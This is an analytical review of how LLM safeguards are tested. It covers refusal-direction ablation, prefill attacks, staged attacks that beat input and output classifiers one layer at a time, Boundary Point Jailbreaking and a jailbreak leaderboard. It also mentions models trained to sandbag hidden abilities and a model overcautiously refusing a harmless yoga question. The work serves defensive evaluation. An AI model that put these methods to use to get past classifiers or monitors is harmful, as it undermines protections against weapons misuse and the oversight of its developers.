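Fine-tuning brought back nearly all of the knowledge after rerouting, but a tester with only these prompt attacks could have concluded that rerouting had erased it. The fine-tuning probably didn't teach the model the answers. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 extracts from harmless biology papers restored more than 25 percentage points, far more than the model could plausibly have learned from them. TAR resisted best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model could barely hold a conversation.

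Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks can do. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt attack on 60 of the 65. The UK AI Security Institute ran that attack and kept it hidden from team members outside the institute.

The paper also concludes that milder tampering predicts which models are vulnerable. The success of embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning correlated with the success of prompt attacks. For the institute's attack, only pruning and benign fine-tuning showed a clear relationship. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack raised the forecast's correlation with the true results from 0.77 to 0.83, but adding them didn't consistently improve forecasts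 of the average prompt attack.

The evidence for a cautious estimate is weaker than the result of 64 out of 65 suggests. All the models descend from one Llama model, and most are snapshots from the same few training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. GCG, one of the prompt attacks, also ran for only 10 to 50 steps instead of its usual 500, and a longer search might have beaten fine-tuning more often.

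The estimate is also loose. For seven of the eight methods, the best version scored 57–71% after tampering but only 27–39% after the best prompt attack. Knowing that fine-tuning defeats all of these methods would do little to help a developer choose between them.

The jailbreak experiments are a harder test of both conclusions. The team tested nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on all eight, but with so few models, the team found no reliable correlation between tampering and those prompt attacks. They then tried Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Tampering results correlated well with Cascade's, but tampering was not generally more successful. Tampering therefore did not provide a reliable ceiling for the strongest unseen attack, the kind for which a developer would need one.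 The ceiling describes how a particular set of attacks compared, and the next attack may exceed it.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examined which quick tests rank models in the same order as a much larger set of attacks. The larger set used six methods that together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, on 33 small open models. Across model families, embedding attacks had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full set (1 would be a perfect match), while the simpler method of asking the harmful questions without any attack had a correlation of 0.94.

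Plain questions needed at least 50 requests to work well, because robust models answer so few of them. Embedding attacks did better with fewer requests and better predicted the size of the success rate. But a tester who only wants to rank models may not need white-box access. Anyone who claims that tampering predicts robustness should compare it with asking plain questions.

### One direction for refusal

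White-box access can also explain why a defence fails. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

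Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction lies along the first axis. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and each layer has a candidate direction at each of several token positions. The team kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

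To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In the example, this sets the first number to zero and leaves the second alone.

The team tested this on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. When the team added it instead, the models refused even harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to describe the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

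An attacker with the weights can make the removal permanent. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model this way cost less than $5 in computing and needed no examples of harmful answers. The edited models did about as well as before on most standard tests. On HarmBench, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79% of requests. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with only 23% with its default safety instructions, but 80% without them. Anyone running the model could leave those instructions out.

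The same measurements show how a prompt attack can work. Arditi and colleagues examined an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix added, the components that contribute most to the refusal direction attended less to the harmful request and more to the suffix, and the direction became about as weak as it is for a harmless prompt. It stayed strong with a random suffix of the same length. This was one adversarial suffix on one small model, but TriageFuzz, which rewrites the words that trigger refusal in an open model, shows that attackers can use similar information.

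Later work has revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of the revisions. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

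The original experiment still shows that a simple edit, removing one direction, can switch off most refusals in many open models. It doesn't show that this direction is the whole refusal mechanism, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is unclear. If a model keeps refusing after a tester removes one direction, other directions may therefore be causing the refusals.

### Safety in the first few words

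In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found a different weakness in Llama 2 and Gemma, which safety training had mostly taught to begin with a refusal. They compared each safety-trained model with the model it was built from, token by token. The two assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request, but similar probabilities to later tokens.

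*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation based on the tendency of language models to continue as they began. A reply that opens with an apology usually remains a refusal, so training can produce refusals by changing only the opening. This would also explain why GCG aims for an opening like "Sure, here is", since little would then stop the model from complying.

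Prefilling exploits the weakness directly, and anyone running an open model can do it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) tested 23 prefill attacks on 50 models from six providers. All the models were vulnerable, and success rates often exceeded 95%.

Shallow safety is common but not inevitable. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for it comes from selected models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that lowered the probability of unsafe text throughout the reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training, and the models resisted prefilling better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it commits to an answer. This safety training has the most effect around the point where the model decides,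 and little at the first tokens.

The activations of ordinary models also seem to contain more information about harm than their replies reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply got longer, a signal that a tester who saw only the text would have missed. The signal was strong only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the activations at that marker.

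### Failures that no user can cause

A chatbot user cannot edit the model's activations, so a developer can reasonably ask why failing under such edits should be considered a weakness of a hosted model. Schwinn and Geisler concede part of the point, calling embedding attacks unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models.

A successful embedding attack doesn't prove that any text prompt would have the same effect, because most sets of embeddings correspond to no text. Every text prompt does correspond to a set of embeddings, so if a tester could prove that no embeddings of a given length jailbreak a model, no prompt of that length would either. There is some evidence that internal attacks exploit peculiarities of one network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that altered images often fooled other image classifiers too, while alterations to one classifier's internal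 representations seemingly did not work on others.

The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models, however, because every user can tamper with them. Che and colleagues point out that Meta reported no tampering tests before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3. Someone who steals a model's weights can tamper with them too, and avoids any filters that the developer runs separately from the model.

Fine-tuning services give customers some of what access to the weights would. In earlier work cited by Che and colleagues, researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. But a provider can screen the training data and keep its filters running, so a test on the weights alone may overstate what customers could do. Some hosted services have also offered prefilling. Beyer and colleagues noted in February 2025 that Claude models allowed it.

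For other hosted models, tampering is useful mainly as an early warning. If fine-tuning quickly restores knowledge that unlearning was meant to erase, the developer knows that the model still has it and that some prompt might bring it out. The developer can then look for such a prompt, but whether one exists is unconfirmed until someone finds it.

Tampering results are misleading when people treat them as a measurement of risk to users. A 100% success rate for embedding attacks doesn't mean customers will succeed 100% of the time, or that two models with that score are equally easy to jailbreak. Fine-tuning on harmful material can give a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. Tampering with a model also provides no information about a separate classifier that reads its prompts and replies.

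### What white-box tools have missed

Relying on GCG can also make a model look safer than it is, for prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with the text-only attack TAP on the same prompt-injection tasks. TAP succeeded on Qwen3-4B 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. TAP was also faster, taking about 2.4 hours to build an attack for many tasks, compared with about 22 for GCG. GPT-5 wrote TAP's attacks, and when the weaker GPT-5 Mini wrote them, TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%. The capability of the model writing the attacks therefore mattered more than the level of access.

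In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), GCG did little better on Llama and Gemma than no attack. Simple prefills, which need control of the start of the reply but no gradients, did several times better. One prefill got Qwen to comply with 98% of requests, although Qwen complied least often of the three models without an attack.

Most automated attacks send a single prompt, so they can also miss failures that arise over a conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that hired expert red-teamers, talking to defended models through an ordinary chat interface, succeeded against four defences much more often than six automated attacks did. Using only text, the red-teamers also recovered biosecurity knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU.

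Tampering with a model's weights or activations can also miss a failure. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models trained to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Copying a fixed pattern into the activations recovered 99% of the ability. But when the researchers added Circuit Breakers training to the password-protected models, the same edit recovered nothing, and fine-tuning and the other edits they tried recovered at most 19%. A user with the password could still reach the ability without access to the weights. This form of concealment is much less secure than a cryptographic backdoor, because it is known to defeat only the methods the researchers tried.

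## Layered safeguards: block signals, component access and logs

Testers who attack a whole system usually learn only that it refused, not whether the refusal came from the input classifier, the model's own training, the output classifier or a restriction on the account. That makes it hard to tell how well each layer works.

### How one layer hides another

Suppose a system has two layers, an input classifier and an output classifier, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The chance of success is

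P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the failures are independent, prompts that get past the first layer are no more likely than others to get past the second, so the last term is the second layer's ordinary miss rate. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 attack prompts in three such systems.

| System | First layer misses | Second layer would miss if it checked every attack | Both miss |
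|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent failures | 100 (1%) | 5,000 (50%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| B, independent failures | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| C, same miss rates as B, but failures overlap | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |

A and B look equally robust from outside, but A depends almost entirely on its first layer. If an attacker finds a reliable way past that layer, about half of the attacks on A will succeed, compared with 5% on B. The tester is unlikely to notice this weakness, because only 100 of the 10,000 prompts reach A's second layer.

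In system C, every prompt that gets past the second layer also gets past the first. Each layer is as good as the matching layer in B, but ten times as many attacks get through both. A developer who tested C's layers separately and multiplied their miss rates would predict that 0.5% of attacks get through, when 5% do.

Layers of different kinds may be less likely to miss the same attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared a probe, which reads the model's activations, with two separate classifier models, one smaller and one larger, that read the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the probe's scores correlated less closely with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the probe's and the larger classifier's scores also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores. However, these attacks were recorded, so nobody had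 adapted them to the combination. An attacker who searches for prompts that get past both layers may find shared failures that the recordings don't contain.

A developer can measure what each layer contributes by switching layers on one at a time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for an early version of Anthropic's system. The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content from which a language model generates the classifiers' training examples. The team replayed a sample of prompts from their human red-teaming:

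| Layers switched on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (a model trained only to be helpful) | 16% |
| Trained refusal | 14% |
| Trained refusal and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The attack success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them through. They had also written the prompts to get past trained refusal, so this test probably understates how much refusal helps against ordinary misuse. The output classifier lowered the rate from 2% to 0.5%, stopping three quarters of the remaining successful attacks, but an outsider would have seen only the final rate.

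### Attacking one layer at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered system and attacked it with different amounts of information. The team, from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open model. Each classifier was the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, prompted with instructions and a few examples. The thresholds were so strict that the system refused 15% of harmless queries, too many for most products.

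The ordinary black-box baseline was Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), which uses a language model to reword requests with persuasion techniques. The test requests came from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously dangerous questions about weapons, and an attack counted only if the judge gave the answer full marks for being specific and convincing. With 40 rewordings per request, PAP succeeded on 99% of the requests against the bare model but on none with the classifiers on. Two other black-box attacks, including Best-of-N with 1,000 variations per request, also scored zero.

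The input classifier blocked anything that scored above 0.047. It gave one plain question about chemical weapons 1.0000 and PAP's rewording of it 0.9998, so it blocked both. Without the classifiers, the model refused the plain question but answered the reworded one. PAP had overcome the model's refusal, one of the three layers, but someone testing the whole system would have seen no difference between the two prompts.

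The staged attack, STACK, beats the layers separately and then combines the results. PAP provides a rewording that the model will answer. An automated search then finds text that gets the request past the input classifier, and another finds text that gets the reply past the output classifier. The order matters because a prompt that the input classifier blocks provides no information about the later layers. The attacker has to know which layer, if any, blocked each prompt, but needs no scores or gradients from the target.

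The staged attack unlocked 71% of the requests, again with 40 rewordings for each. It used about $1,000 of computing, not counting earlier experiments. The 71% came from the best of four combinations of text. The other three did worse, even though their parts had worked separately.

McKenzie and colleagues also built a version for attackers who can't tell which layer blocked them. They developed the attack on a stand-in system with different classifiers, whose scores they could read, and then used the results on the original target. The attack succeeded on 33% of the requests for about $30 of computing. Each request needed only 40 queries to the target, so the attack would be harder to spot in the logs.

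| Attack | Information from the target | Requests unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | None used to adapt the attack | 0% |
| Transferred attack | A check of the finished text against each classifier | 33% |
| Staged attack | Which layer blocked each prompt | 71% |

The attack that scored 33% relied partly on access an outsider would not have. To save time, the team chose the best pieces of text by testing them on the target's individual classifiers. They argue that an attacker could instead choose the pieces by trying combinations on the whole system, but they didn't test this. The block signal doesn't explain the whole rise from 0% to 71%, because PAP doesn't learn from its failures, while the staged attack ran long searches. Running the same searches with the block signal hidden would have isolated its effect.

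Some deployed systems have revealed this signal to anyone. When McKenzie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, its programming interface showed which component had blocked a prompt. GPT-5's did not, but the team could often infer the component from the timing of the block. Working layer by layer, they found jailbreaks for both models. On Opus 4, one template worked on 79 of 100 harmful biology questions, and on all 100 when a language model could reword them. Much of this work was manual. Opus 4's input classifier blocked every attempt made by automated search alone, and the search became useful only after a person had found a trick that sometimes worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have since fixed some of the weaknesses.

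McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look alike and run every prompt through all the layers, so that the response time doesn't show which layer blocked a prompt. These measures would also make diagnosis harder for outside testers. A developer can avoid that by privately giving chosen testers the block signal, as OpenAI did for the firms that tested Astra.

### Guessing the layer from the reply

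Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to locate failing layers from replies alone. They assumed that a system has four checkpoints, one each for the prompt's wording, the prompt's intent, the reply's wording and the reply's intent. They devised 13 ways of rewriting a harmful request, each meant to get past one checkpoint, and ran 3,312 tests on three models. Their score gives no credit for a full refusal, a third for a few details, two thirds for most of the answer and full credit for all of it.

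| Checkpoint the rewrite was meant to beat | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the prompt | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Intent of the prompt | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the reply | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Intent of the reply | 82% | 80% | 78% |

The scores don't establish Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's conclusion that defences at the output stage are the weakest, because nobody observed an output filter pass a harmful reply or confirmed that one was running. A model without any filters could produce the same table if its trained refusal is weaker against some wordings than others.

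The rewrites aimed at the reply also include the same kind of innocent framing as those aimed at the prompt's intent, so their higher scores may come from combining two tricks. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju acknowledge this, and call their sequence of checkpoints an abstraction. Some rewrites change the question from how to commit a crime to how to detect one, and a good answer to the new question may not be harmful. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the targets, although it agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 sampled replies.

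The study is better evidence about how rewording affects a harmful request. Disguising the letters of a harmful word worked slightly less well than asking plainly, while claiming a defensive purpose worked far better. To locate a layer, a tester needs a signal that differs between layers. Response time can provide one. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju cite an earlier study, *MASTERKEY*, that used response time to infer that several chatbots were checking both prompts and replies.

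### What human testers found

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers largely by paying people to break them. In the first programme, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

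None of the 113 reports unlocked all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes this result less impressive. Many of the best attacks exploited the judge instead of the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that earned marks for their length.

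Anthropic then made the classifiers much less strict. Anthropic reports that the first generation cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic. Participants in a later public challenge with eight questions spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the system. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a fully universal jailbreak.

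*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports tests of four later systems. It records a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
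| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system (probe, then probe and classifier) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The production system has the best rate, but it also had the fewest queries. At the rate of the first system in the table, its 198,000 queries would have yielded about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes the queries were independent, but a few skilled people may have sent many of the ones that mattered. The programmes also used different questions and rewards. The improvement is plausible because the design removes known weaknesses, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how large it is.

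Who does the testing also matters. Paid testers found no attack that made the two-stage system answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### One bit per query

Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, describe an automated attack that works with almost no information. After each query, the attacker learns only whether the classifier flagged it, a single yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and it carries much less when the attacker can predict it:

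information per query = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the prompt gets through. If p is 0.5, each query provides one bit of information, and if the classifier flags everything, each query provides none. If p is one in a thousand, each query provides about 0.011 bits, so the attacker needs nearly 90 queries to learn as much as one query provides when p is 0.5.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) looks for queries with less predictable results. It starts with heavily garbled versions of a harmful question, which the classifier is less likely to flag, and reduces the garbling as the attack improves. At each level it keeps only the "boundary points", the garbled questions that get past the classifier with some of the current attack strings but not with others. Any other question gives the same result for every string, so it can't show which string is better. If only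 1% of the garbled questions are boundary points, a random batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

Davies and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, used BPJ against the classifiers that guarded two deployed models from biological misuse in November 2025. They asked questions that had not been used in the search and scored the answers by the technical details they contained.

| | Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5's input classifier |
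|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts, averaged over questions | 39.9% | 94.3% |

Simple follow-up prompting raised the scores on Claude to 68% on average and 80.4% for the best of 50. The averages leave out empty replies, so an attacker's typical attempt would score lower. The two systems faced different questions, so the table doesn't show which is stronger. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

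The team also compared BPJ with simpler searches on a laboratory classifier, a small GPT-4.1 model prompted to answer only "block" or "allow". All the searches received the same one bit per query. BPJ succeeded after about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. A search that used garbled questions without selecting boundary points took about five times as long on average, and a search that tried random strings never succeeded.

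A tester who tried only random strings could have sent 30,000 queries without a success, while a better search with the same access would have found a working string in about the same number of queries. So when fuzzing finds nothing, the reason may be a poor search rather than the tester's lack of access. Davies and colleagues don't report a random search against the two deployed classifiers, so the direct evidence for this comes from the laboratory.

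The costs of $330 and $210 understate the attack's difficulty because they exclude the months of research needed to develop the method. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter account, reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with help. The team also used accounts exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. BPJ defeats only the classifier, so the team used a separate, handmade jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals. UK AISI says this kind of jailbreak is much easier to find than an attack on the classifiers.

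Anthropic has changed its system since these tests. The attack on Claude came just before the December 2025 trial of the production system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so the scores may not apply to that design. Anthropic's preliminary work suggests that probes may resist BPJ better than classifiers that read text. Randomly switching between two similar classifiers may also help, even when BPJ can beat each one alone.

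### What logs add

A developer's logs can record which layer acted, each layer's score and the account's history, all of which a black-box tester would have to guess. During the first programme for Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. From outside, the fault would have looked like a weak classifier, and the developer might have retrained a classifier that was working.

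A classifier's score needs to be read alongside the rest of the log. In the chemical weapons example from *STACK*, the output classifier scored the reply to the plain question at only 0.0007 because the model had refused, so there was nothing harmful to flag. Without the logged reply, that score could be mistaken for a miss.

Scores just above the threshold can reveal attacks that almost worked. With the threshold at 0.047, prompts that score 0.05 and 0.9998 produce the same refusal, but the first might get through after one more rewording, or if the developer raised the threshold slightly to reduce false alarms. A developer can use the log to find these prompts and work on them first.

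Repeated flags expose BPJ, which can't avoid them because every boundary point is, by definition, a question that the classifier flags with at least one of the current attack strings. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the developer banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone.

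Batch-level monitoring works only if the developer can connect the interactions. McKenzie and colleagues found that weaknesses in identity checks let them start conversations with GPT-5 that OpenAI did not link to their earlier ones. Their transferred attack also needed so few queries that it would have left little to detect. Once BPJ has produced a working string, someone else can use it from a new account without repeating the search. Batch-level monitoring is therefore better at detecting an attack while it is being developed than when it is used later.

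Real traffic also shows how many ordinary requests the safeguards would block. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in a shadow deployment, a trial in which the system makes decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. This is far below the first prototype's 44%, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the system's resistance to red-teamers.

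The flag rate doesn't show how many jailbreaks the system missed, because an attack that gets past every layer leaves no flag and looks like an ordinary conversation in the log. To estimate how common such attacks are, the developer has to review a random sample of unflagged conversations. If reviewers checked 3,000 and found no jailbreaks, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.1%. A service with a million conversations a day could still miss up to 1,000 jailbreaks a day at that rate.

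## Deployed models tested from outside

Anyone with an account can test a deployed model by sending it prompts, and can compare several companies' models by sending them the same prompts. FAR.AI did this in the summer of 2026 with flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, and released a ranking called the AI Security Leaderboard in July.

### How FAR.AI chose its attacks

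Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe a collection of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team usually adapted a technique instead of copying it, because companies tend to patch jailbreaks whose exact wording has become well known. The techniques play four roles:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document.
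- 21 augmentations make the model more likely to comply, for example by claiming authority.
- 17 transformations change the form of the request, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

The team tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million valid combinations, which it calls variants. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 from techniques that tend to work well in practice. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

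Timm and colleagues used only static attacks. They left out methods that revise a prompt based on the target's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running a separate search for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. The random part of the test is closer to the original Unix fuzzer than to GPTFuzzer, because it generates many inputs without using the results to choose later ones.

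The team tried the variants on 360 harmful requests, split equally among five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are for specific technical information and give no reason, and the other half make the harmful purpose plain. Outside experts reviewed the technical half. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with legitimate work.

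GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the replies, scoring whether each one complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, notes on an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, a simpler judge that looks for an agreeable opening no longer works, because newer models may open helpfully and then leave out everything dangerous.

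Each variant had to pass three stages, which the team scored separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Requests in the domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A variant that passed the last stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. Testing every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 attacks per model, while the first stage took only 60,000.

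### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built variants | Average spend per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

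Grok and Gemini were weaker in some domains than in others. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model. Ten of the expert-built variants were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

A likely reason is that these companies had put filters on biology first. A company's service can block a request before the model writes anything, and the testers could tell these blocks from the model's own refusals. When they sent requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked 97% to 100% of those in biology and almost none of the others. Grok's blocked 81% to 83% in biology, 39% in chemistry and at most 8% in any other domain. Filters can't be the whole explanation, because Grok was still easy to break in chemistry.

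Anthropic's service blocked every plain request to Fable 5 in all five domains. OpenAI's service blocked most plain biology and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but at most a fifth in any other domain, so the model itself must have refused most of the rest. These figures cover only plain requests, so they don't show which layer stopped the jailbreak attempts.

Gleave thinks companies started with biology partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it and partly because harmful biology questions are easier to separate from harmless ones.

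### What a jailbreak costs to find

The average spend divides the money FAR.AI spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the expected cost of searching until the first success. Their imagined attacker takes the variants in random order and tries each on eight requests. If a variant works on at least half of them, the attacker continues to 103 requests to make sure it is reliable. In words, the formula is

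expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × correction for near-duplicates

and in symbols

expected cost = c̄ × [K₁ + s̄(K − K₁)] × (V / W) × R

Here c̄ is the average price of an attempt, K₁ is the number of attempts in the quick screen (8), K is the number in the full test (103), and s̄ is the average chance that a variant passes the screen. V is the number of variants, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. R is 1 if the successful variants are all different and rises if they resemble each other.

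Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of variants pass the quick screen, and 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant and tries 50 variants, which costs about $44. If R is 1.5, the estimate rises to $66, compared with $386 without the quick screen.

The correction R is debatable because an attacker who draws at random from this pool needs the same number of draws on average whether or not the successful variants resemble each other. R makes more sense as an allowance for uncertainty, since 20 versions of one trick are weaker evidence about a new pool than 20 separate tricks.

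Outside biology, the expected search cost was $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These figures changed under different assumptions, but Grok remained the cheapest model to break and Gemini the next cheapest.

The order of the domains is less stable. In the launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI calls cyber Grok's weakest domain and gives its cost as $24, but by expected search cost, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206. The average cost of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain was $58. FAR.AI describes that sum in the announcement as enough for an attack that worked in every domain it tested, but no jailbreak was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

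All these costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They also leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts.

### How to read the zeros

The zeros are strong evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist this kind of attack better than Gemini does. If 1.8% of random variants were universal on Fable 5, as on Gemini, the chance of finding none in a sample of 1,000 would be less than one in ten million. In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level, while Gemini and Grok ran at their highest. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the medium setting probably didn't help Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

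The zeros are much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. By the rule of three, after 1,000 random failures, up to about 0.3% of the pool could still be universal, or about 300,000 of the 100 million variants. For any one core strategy, up to 7% of the variants could be universal, because only about 43 random variants of each strategy were tested. The 500 expert-built variants don't lower these limits, because they weren't chosen at random.

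FAR.AI converts the 0.3% into a dollar cost. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That wording is too strong, because the formula gives an average cost and a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of variants were universal, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the $14,200. The figure is also the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which random search found nothing, including Grok on biology, so it can't show which is most secure.

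A skilled attacker could need to test even fewer variants to find a universal one. The red-teamer's variants were 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

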